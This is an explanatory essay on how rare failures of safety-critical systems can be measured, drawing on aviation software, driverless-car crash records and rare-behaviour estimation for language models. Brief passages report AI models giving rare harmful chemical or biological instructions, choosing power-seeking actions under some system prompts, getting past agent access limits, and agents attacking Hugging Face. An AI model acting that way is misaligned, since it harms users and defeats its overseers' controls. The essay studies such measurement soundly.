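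Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification and let the versions vote. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only if at least two are wrong at once. If each fails once in a million inputs and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. Testers can measure a rate of one in a million, so independence would let them calculate a rate far too small to measure.

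Different versions of a program can fail together, like the three flight computers in one leaky bay, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Butler and Finelli go further and argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably not reveal a single joint failure. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent, and their estimate of the system's reliability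 would be far too high. To rule out this error, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

The same problem would arise for a developer who uses one AI model to catch another's mistakes and multiplies their failure rates. Two models trained on much the same text may well overlook the same things.

### What a clean record predicts

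Passengers and regulators want to know how likely a system is to get through its working life without failing, and a 95 percent limit on the failure rate does not give that probability. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, reliability researchers at City University in London, addressed this in 1993 with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible failure rate is before any testing, and revises it as results come in.

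Suppose that the assessor has no opinion and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates have become implausible, and the revised distribution is te^(−λt). A system with failure rate λ survives another s hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging over all possible rates gives the probability that this system survives:

∫ te^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

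A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have a 99 percent chance of getting through a given period, it would need to have already run without failing for 99 times as long.

An assessor who has watched a careful development team at work can start from a more favourable prior. In the family of priors that Littlewood and Wright use, this can have the same effect as adding imaginary failure-free tests. An assessor with a million real tests who wants to claim a failure rate of one in a billion needs a prior equivalent to nearly three billion more, so almost all of her confidence comes from what she believed before testing.

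Assessors also find it hard to say exactly what they believe about every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, they then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and use the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

For example, suppose that an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program contains no dangerous error, and has no idea how often it would fail if it did contain one. The program then runs for t hours without failing. Let y be the probability that a faulty version would have passed this test. The chance of surviving another t hours is

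(0.9 + 0.1y²) / (0.9 + 0.1y).

The lowest value of this expression is about 0.97, when y is a little under one half. Even on the worst assumption about the possible fault, the assessor can give the program about a 97 percent chance of surviving, compared with 50 percent under the flat prior. For a future period 100 times as long as the test, this minimum falls to about 90.5 percent, barely more than she believed before testing began.

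Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method by finding the worst case across a collection of Bayesian inference problems. All of this work still requires a prior, but it shows how evidence about development and evidence from testing can support each other. Aviation has plenty of evidence about how its software was developed. Developers of language models have much less, and they could hardly claim to be 90 percent sure that no prompt will draw a dangerous answer.

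### Testing by the conversation

Butler and Finelli's pessimism applies to systems that handle many inputs a second. They also calculated how the expected testing time changes when inputs arrive less often, if a tester can still run each one in a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
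| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A system that acts once a month can thus be tested to an extremely low failure rate in a little over two weeks. Butler and Finelli gave this little attention because a flight control system can't limit how many inputs it receives, and slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

A chatbot has some of the advantages of a slow system. A tester can treat each conversation as a single input and count how many go seriously wrong. She can also run as many identical copies of the model as she can pay for. If a conversation takes a minute, one copy would need about 5,700 years to get through three billion of them, but 100,000 copies could finish in three weeks. At an assumed two cents a conversation, this would cost $60 million, which is a lot for one test, but a large AI company could afford it.

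These advantages shrink when the model works as an agent, taking thousands of actions over hours or days to complete a task. Each test then takes much longer and has many more points where something can go wrong.

Even in ordinary conversations, a failure rate of one in a billion can produce many failures a year if a service is widely used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If each had ten conversations a week, ChatGPT would handle eight billion conversations, and that rate would produce eight failures a week, or more than 400 a year. If each had only one a week, it would produce about 42 failures a year.

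Even 42 failures a year would be far too many if each one gave someone effective help with a biological weapon. At ten conversations per user, OpenAI would need a failure rate below about one in four trillion to expect no more than one such case in ten years. Establishing that rate would take more than 12 trillion test conversations without a failure, equivalent to thirty years of the service's traffic.

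The factor of three comes from the zero-failure bound. If a service will handle N conversations, a limit of one expected failure means a rate of 1/N, which requires 3N tests with no failures. Testing parallel copies of the model does not change this ratio, because users run copies in parallel too. For failures that must practically never happen, a developer would have to run about three times as many test conversations as users will ever have with the model. For less serious failures, a limit of one in a million or ten million may be enough, and developers can readily run the three million or thirty million test conversations required.

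### The cost of judging the answers

The calculation so far assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. For a language model, checking may take more resources than any other part of testing. Nobody can read three billion conversations, so testers use a grader, usually another AI model, to pick out the failures.

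Suppose that the grader misses a fraction m of the failures. If the model fails at a rate p, the tester sees failures only at the rate p(1 − m). A clean result from n tests therefore shows that p(1 − m) is below 3/n, and the limit on the true rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − m)).

If a grader misses half the failures, the number of tests needed rises from three billion to six billion. It rises to 30 billion if the grader misses 90 percent, and to 300 billion if it misses 99 percent. If the grader misses every failure of a certain kind, such as a subtle security flaw in code the model wrote, no number of tests can establish an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

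The tester also has to know m. She can estimate it by giving the grader a set of known failures. If the grader catches all 300 in a set, then by the same rule of three it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of failures like those. But when a test has turned up no real failures, she has to get the known ones elsewhere, perhaps by writing them herself or taking them from weaker models. The failures that a good model produces once in a billion conversations could look different from these.

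False alarms also take time to review. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it will flag 300,000 in a test of three billion. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. The tester can make the grader less sensitive, but it will then miss more failures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers cannot wait for the rarest failures, so some researchers try to infer their frequency from smaller tests. Wu and Hilton explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no examples, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To distinguish these two probabilities, a tester needs more information from each test than whether the model failed.

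*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 and answers harmfully once has an elicitation probability of 0.001. An ordinary test may not turn up that harmful answer, but the query is still far more likely to produce one than a query with an elicitation probability of one in a billion.

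Their method works in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test set.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line relating a transformed version of these probabilities to how rare such queries are, both on logarithmic scales.
4. Extend the line to predict the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017. A model that seemed safe in a test of 1,000 queries would then give a harmful answer to the worst of 100,000 user queries about once in every 60 attempts.

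The straight line has some basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fits the transformed elicitation probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although it could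 give the same instructions in many other words.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was wrong by a factor of about 250. They report that 72 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler one.

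The researchers' other forecasts were more accurate. When they forecast the share of system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that would lead the model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, the average error was a factor of about 11. In a smaller experiment, they counted how often whole answers contained a key piece of information, and their forecasts for the worst query were typically within a factor of 1.5. Such errors may be tolerable for a developer deciding where to look for problems. They are harder to accept in a certificate, where a factor of 50 would move an aircraft failure most of the way from one severity class's target to the next.

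The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the test queries always came from the same source as the queries on which failures were being predicted. Going from 1,000 queries to three billion means extrapolating by a factor of three million, though Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. Butler and Finelli's warning about reliability models also applies here. A model that is accurate for moderate failure rates may not be accurate for extremely low ones, and no practical experiment can determine whether it is.

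Extrapolating a line through the ten worst queries can also miss failures with a different cause. If a model behaves badly only when it sees a certain phrase, and no test query contains anything close to that phrase, the queries' elicitation probabilities will not reflect the problem.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapt a method called multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. They define a series of intermediate levels, each of which a sample reaches fairly often from the one before, and multiply the probabilities of passing each level. For example, nine levels with a one-in-ten chance of passing each give a probability of one in a billion, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate the chance at every level. Their program moves through the model's activations, the numbers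 it computes internally, and keeps the samples that come closest to the target.

Wu and Hilton estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and compared them with close approximations of the true values, which they obtained by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. This was possible because the models were tiny, with one to four layers. The target was also simple. They estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token.

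Methods that searched for inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. A method from Wu and Hilton that recombines parts of the activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. For someone checking for catastrophic failures, an estimate of zero would be the worst result, so they may prefer a method that overestimates.

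Splitting requires a score that shows how close the model is to failing. For a single token, the model's own outputs supply that score, but it is much less clear how to measure how close a polite conversation is to becoming help with a cyberattack. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method for whole answers, in which Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make unsafe answers common, collect a sample, and then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model would have been to produce it. This gives the risk of one fixed query with far fewer samples than waiting for unsafe answers to occur would take, but a tester still has to know which queries to try.

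### Levy and Perl's certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) takes aviation as its model and proposes a two-stage certification process based on statistical testing. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs within which the system must meet it. Then the developer uses a statistical test to establish whether the system's failure rate is below δ. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat it.

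The first stage has merit. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and Levy and Perl want an authority to answer it openly before anyone tests the product. Stating δ and the range of inputs would also make the certificate a specific claim that a later test could contradict.

The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Perl explain them with the example of a camera system that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake. RoMA takes one image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example by adding glare or lens scratches. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results,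 and adds a margin for sampling error.

The method uses a normal curve to estimate the probability of failures that do not appear in the sample, so its estimate depends mostly on whether the scores follow that curve. On a normal curve, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average. A sample of 1,000 altered images will rarely contain anything beyond three or four. A statistical check can confirm that the scores look normal near the middle, but it provides almost no evidence about the far tail, which determines the estimated failure rate.

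Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail this check when the alterations are random typing errors. In that case they withhold the formal guarantee and suggest a different kind of alteration, such as replacing words with synonyms, which usually produces normally distributed scores. The certificate would then cover the alterations that suit the method, which may not be the ones that users make.

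They also point out that RoMA's estimates can be accurate even without normality. In one comparison, RoMA estimated a model's robustness at 94.44 percent when the true figure was 94.61. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a system that fails about 5 percent of the time, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

The margin for sampling error raises a separate problem. gRoMA calculates it from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1 but is very cautious. For n images and 99 percent confidence, the margin is

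√(ln 100 / 2n).

Levy and Perl use the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ in their example and say that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. With a margin of 10⁻⁹, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, each of which needs its own set of altered copies. At a billion images a second, the test would take 73 years. The zero-failure bound needs only 4.6 billion tests for the same confidence, so at this level their method needs a sample about 500 million times as large.

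The certificate would have two further gaps. The authority's limit in the example is a probability per hour, but the test produces a probability per image, and a camera may take tens of thousands of images in an hour. The test also starts from images that the system already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the system never recognises. For example, a system could be very robust to glare and still miss people in wheelchairs.

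Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attackers, just as aviation leaves sabotage out of its failure probabilities. This is reasonable for a braking system, since most drivers never encounter anyone trying to fool the camera, but people try to fool language models every day. An attacker searches for a prompt that works and can then share it with thousands of others. A prompt that ordinary users would write once in a billion conversations may become common within a day, so its frequency in a random sample is of little use for predicting the harm it will do.

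Levy and Perl describe the braking example as a proof of concept and leave the certification of a real system to future work. Their method is much more practical at modest targets. For a margin of one in 100, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 images or prompts, and for one in 1,000, about 2.3 million. Limits like these could already be informative for language models, because some of their failures are common enough to find without a billion conversations. Levy and Perl cite research in which small wording changes that preserved the meaning switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

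## Service experience as evidence of reliability

No manufacturer can test an airliner for a billion hours before selling it, but airlines may fly a popular type for hundreds of millions of hours afterwards. John Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that the aviation industry owes most of its knowledge of reliability to this later experience. Downer studies the sociology of technology at the University of Bristol. His argument has five steps:

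1. Before a design enters service, engineers know it only through tests and models, which simplify the world.
2. To claim ten times the reliability, engineers must account for circumstances ten times rarer, which their tests and models are more likely to omit.
3. Tests and calculation alone therefore cannot establish that a new design will fail less than once in a billion hours.
4. Airliners nevertheless achieve reliability of that order, and regulators have mostly predicted it correctly.
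5. The knowledge must come from somewhere else. Downer's answer is decades of investigating failures in designs that change slowly.

Downer (2017) compares airliners with infantry rifles in *The Aviation Paradox*. An army knows how reliable a rifle is because it has counted how often that rifle fails. Downer thinks regulators treat a new airliner much the same way, although their documents present the result as a calculation. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, judge that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new type to be about as reliable as the old ones.

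### Circumstances that tests omit

Even a simple test depends on judgements about what matters in real use. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Specialists still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire, and how fast.

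The historians of engineering Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant have doubted that such uncertainties matter much. Vincenti described engineering as a search for what is useful rather than what is true, and Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most products. A kettle maker who is wrong about something that happens once in a million boilings may never find out. But anyone who promises a billion hours without a catastrophe has to be right about almost everything.

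*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how Boeing divided the 737's metal skin into panels about ten inches square, with straps between them to redirect cracks. If the skin tore, a small flap was supposed to open and release the cabin pressure harmlessly. The design allowed for a crack 40 inches long. In April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of aluminium, and corrosion and metal fatigue caused the failure. Engineers knew that these early fuselages could crack, but they expected the cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them.

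Volcanic ash exposed a similar gap in 1982, when a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The pilots restarted them at a lower altitude. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the industry had considered a quadruple engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. A fault tree leaves out causes that nobody has thought of, and calculating the probabilities of the known causes more carefully does not correct that omission.

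These cases support Downer's claim that calculation alone cannot establish ultrahigh reliability. An assessor may also rely on evidence that the developers worked carefully, but then needs a reason to believe that careful work leads to few failures. In aviation, that reason comes largely from the service record of earlier aircraft.

The Aloha accident also shows that a young fleet's safety record is weak evidence of how the fleet will perform as it ages. The 737 had been in service for twenty years, but few 737s had made as many flights as the one in the accident.

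### The accident record

Downer cites a 1998 calculation by Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang as evidence that airliners are this reliable. They found that a traveller who took a random airline flight every day would go 19,000 years before a fatal crash became more likely than not, a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

Official counts include many accidents that kill nobody, such as when turbulence seriously injures a passenger. The International Civil Aviation Organization counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, of which ten were fatal. The accident rate was 2.56 per million departures, up from 1.87 in 2023.

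In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer infers from the small number of crashes with technical causes that critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures. The record supports this only for the average system. Suppose that system failures destroy one aircraft in every 100 million hours, and that the aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. The average condition then occurs once in ten billion hours, well within the certification target. But one condition could cause nearly all the losses and occur ten times as often as its target allows. A good accident record is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is safe, but weaker evidence that the manufacturer calculated each probability correctly.

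### Stable designs and new ones

Downer calls the industry's reluctance to adopt new shapes, materials and principles before others have thoroughly tried them "design stability". Two of the largest recent changes were fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically, and composites, which are lighter than aluminium. Both promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades.

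Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers considered Boeing's move to composites in the 787 a radical innovation. Downer replies that this shows how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is. His reply is not entirely convincing, because it would let him count almost any change as stable if engineers had worried about it enough. Military experience with composites does not settle the question either, because fighters and bombers fly in different conditions and for fewer hours. The 787's batteries fit his argument better, since they were a new technology and failed far sooner than Boeing had calculated.

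Concorde is Downer's main example of an airliner that broke with established design. It flew more than twice as fast as other airliners, which required a different wing, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* recounts how, in July 2000, an 18-inch strip of titanium on a Paris runway started a chain of failures that killed 113 people. Downer adds that Concorde housed its engines together in a way the rules forbid for other airliners, and that this contributed to the crash.

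The 14 Concordes that entered service made about 50,000 flights and had one crash. That is a terrible record for an airliner, and Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary types. He may be right, but Concorde did not fly enough in its 27 years of service for anyone to know how reliable it was. The 95 percent confidence interval for its underlying crash rate runs from one in 9,000 flights to one in two million, and the lower rate would have been good for any airliner of the time.

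Stability also does not guarantee that an old record applies to a new version. The 737 MAX was the latest form of a design from the 1960s, and one flight-control function that Boeing added was enough to cause two crashes. Downer acknowledges that small changes can prove disastrous and that regulators can't perfectly define a light modification.

In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, broke away from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty. This failure had a different kind of cause. Early reports suggested that bolts were missing, and in 2025 the NTSB confirmed this and blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately.

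Downer wrote soon after the failure that it did not fit his theory, which concerns mistakes hidden in reasonable engineering beliefs. Engineers have long known how to secure a bolt. He suspected that Boeing's culture had changed and the company had become less willing to make expensive choices for safety, though he warned against drawing large conclusions from a small sample. The failure adds a condition to his argument. An aircraft's record is good evidence about new copies only if the manufacturer still builds them as carefully as before.

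### How failures lead to design changes

Service experience improves a design only if someone finds out why it failed. In the early 1950s, Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight because metal fatigue had cracked the cabin at the corners of square openings. The manufacturer had pressure-tested the cabin, but not in conditions close enough to those in service to reveal the weakness. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

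After an accident, the NTSB publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The FAA can, by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft of the type. Its order to switch off the 787's power periodically was one of these. For a more serious problem, an authority can ground the fleet, as happened to Concorde for over a year. The manufacturer also has to apply the lesson to future designs. Boeing collects such lessons in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers use when they start planning a new airliner.

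Aviation accidents have become too rare for the industry to learn everything it needs to know from them. Oliver, Calvard and Potocnik (2017) discuss this difficulty in a study of Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Safety researchers call it "the paradox of almost totally safe systems". Long periods of safe operation end in an occasional catastrophe, partly because people have had little practice with unusual conditions.

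Near misses provide more evidence. An American pilot who takes a wrong turn on a taxiway can report it confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and reporting usually gives the pilot some protection from penalties. Airlines also investigate their own close calls. Downer (2017), a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, describes this practice as a source of crucial insights. An airline may learn as much about a confusing warning from a crew that noticed it in time as from a crew that did not.

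Many of the lessons are specific. For example, investigators may learn how metal fatigues around a particular arrangement of rivets in salty air, but this is useless if the next aircraft has no such rivets. Downer therefore considers investigation and design stability much more valuable together than separately.

Downer contrasts this with nuclear power. Only about 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011, and their designs varied far more than those of airliners. Even if no reactor had ever had an accident, they would not have run long enough to demonstrate the reliability their regulator requires. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts argued that the failed designs had little bearing on other plants. If so, Downer points out, years of safe operation at one plant should have little bearing on the others either.

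### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars fall somewhere between airliners and language models. They depend on machine learning, and their developers change the software often. But they do a well-defined job, and researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take

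3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. To measure a death rate to within 20 percent, one has to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take nearly nine billion miles.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues that compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police. The second study, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo's account of the paper, its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer involving cyclists, with the same reduction for motorcyclists.

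The company has since extended the analysis with much the same methods. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its public data page, covers 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are its counts of crashes with a reported injury, compared with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas:

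| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 57 | 11 | −81% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Following an earlier crash | 46 | 19 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 38 | 6 | −84% |

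Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a driverless car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, which may explain why front-to-rear crashes fell least.

Waymo had about 156 injury crashes of all severities, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 860 expected of human drivers. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 percent. For crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo reports a reduction of 94 percent. That figure is based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50, so the interval is wider, from about 82 to 99 percent, though even the lower end would be a large improvement.

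### Weaknesses in the comparison

Many human drivers never report their crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury figure accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars compare less favorably on those measures.

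The human benchmark is the average driver, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo defends this choice because it wants to know how its cars change the present situation. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data for it. Human drivers' cars are also older than Waymo's on average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study that accounted for this difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

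Crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers are expected to have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust fully for the time of day, and its comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the limits of driving only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results are therefore evidence about roads like these and not about snowy mountain passes, for example.

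Outside researchers also rely on the mileage that companies choose to publish, although federal rules require companies to report crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's, but this method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

The record does not yet allow a useful comparison of death rates. Waymo's published results combine deaths with serious injuries. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 220.6 million miles of human driving would cause about 2.4 deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the zero-failure bound would only put their rate below 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. Bringing the bound down to the human rate takes about 275 million miles without a death. The fleet drove about 50 million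 miles in the first quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would have passed that distance in the summer. But a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is the wrong benchmark for city taxis.

Software updates make the record harder to interpret. Waymo's totals include miles driven by many versions of its software. If the software steadily improves, the average understates how safe the latest version is. But the average could also hide a bad update. At Waymo's rate of serious crashes, a version driven for five million miles would be expected to have about 0.07 such crashes. A version that doubled the risk would raise this to 0.14, a difference too small to detect over that distance.

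Developers can at least correct a known fault quickly across the fleet. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after minor collisions, according to a Reuters report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The remedy was a software update, which works much like an airworthiness directive except that a mechanic does not have to visit each vehicle. But because updating is so easy, the company can also change its product long before it has driven the current version far enough to measure that version's rarest failures.

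### When one model's record can count for the next

Language models have much more service experience than reactors and accumulate it faster than airliners do. If a service handles eight billion conversations a week, a model used for six months takes part in about 200 billion. If none of them went seriously wrong, and someone would have noticed if one had, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below one in 65 billion. But developers replace their most advanced models within months, so by the time they have this evidence, few people may still be using the model it concerns.

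Suppose that the old model fails in a fraction p of conversations. Let d be the fraction in which the new model fails but the old one would not have. The new model's failure rate is then at most

p + d.

A good record shows only that p, the old model's failure rate, is small. The developer can estimate d, the rate of new failures, by giving both models the same conversations and looking for failures that only the new model produces. But showing that d is below one in a billion takes as many conversations without a new failure as testing the new model from scratch would. The old record saves work only if the developer has some other reason to believe that d is small.

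Aircraft engineers often have reason to think that a part's service record still applies after they change something else on the aircraft. If they change the seat fabric, they can trace what the fabric touches and show that the change has no effect on the rudder. They may still be wrong, as with MCAS, but they know which connections to check. When a developer trains a language model further, she adjusts numbers that the model uses for many unrelated tasks, so a change meant to make it better at writing code may affect how it answers a medical question. If she trains a new model from scratch, she may not be able to identify any part that stayed the same.

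For one model's record to count for the next, then, the changes to the model would have to be small in their effect on behaviour, and not merely small in the amount of retraining. The developer would also have to keep several other things fixed, or measure the effect of changing them:

- The instructions, tools and permissions that surround the model. A model that could only write text has no record of what it does with access to a bank account.
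- The users and their tasks. People give a more capable model harder and riskier work, so the operational profile can change even if the product looks the same.
- The definition of a failure and the means of detecting one. If the new model's mistakes are harder to notice, its record will look better than it should.

Attackers complicate the use of service experience as evidence of reliability because they look for weaknesses in each new model. An old model's resistance to known attacks is little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

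Developers might find it easier to keep the safeguards stable than to keep the model stable. For example, a company could use the same limits on what an agent may access with several successive models and investigate every time a model got past them. After a few years, it would know a lot about how those limits fail. The record would still be weaker evidence for a much more capable model, which might find ways around the limits that earlier models missed. But this approach is closer to how aviation learned than starting again with every release would be.

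### Incident reporting for AI in 2026

Driverless cars have the most developed reporting system. The Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, requires companies to report even minor crashes. The agency publishes the reports, so other researchers can check Waymo's crash counts.

For AI in general, the best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on news reports. It is more useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong than for measuring how often they do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used it to estimate a rate for driverless cars of 1.67 incidents per million miles, which is close to the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers. The paper warns against comparing the two rates because the incidents came from several places while the miles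 came only from California, and because the database includes near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police.

Without a measure of use, an incident count can make a system look less safe when its incident rate is falling. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that harmful incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the United States nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the distance driven more than tripled, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4. These rates are approximate because the total distance is based on Waymo's occasional announcements and its estimated market share of 49 to 68 percent.

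A California law in force since January 2026 requires some developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Both laws concentrate on severe events, whereas the aviation industry also learns from many small ones. Neither law requires developers to publish how many conversations or tasks their models handled, which outsiders would need to calculate a failure rate from the reports.

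AI companies have sometimes published detailed investigations, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But a rival that reads such a report has no obligation to check its own models for the same fault. In aviation, a directive can require every operator of an aircraft type to check for a fault, including operators that have never had the problem.

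## Whether AI evaluations measure the intended property

Counting failures, whether in tests or in years of service, requires first deciding what a failure is. A cracked wing is easy to classify, but it is often hard to decide what counts as a failure in a language model. If the evaluation counts the wrong thing, testing more conversations will not correct the error.

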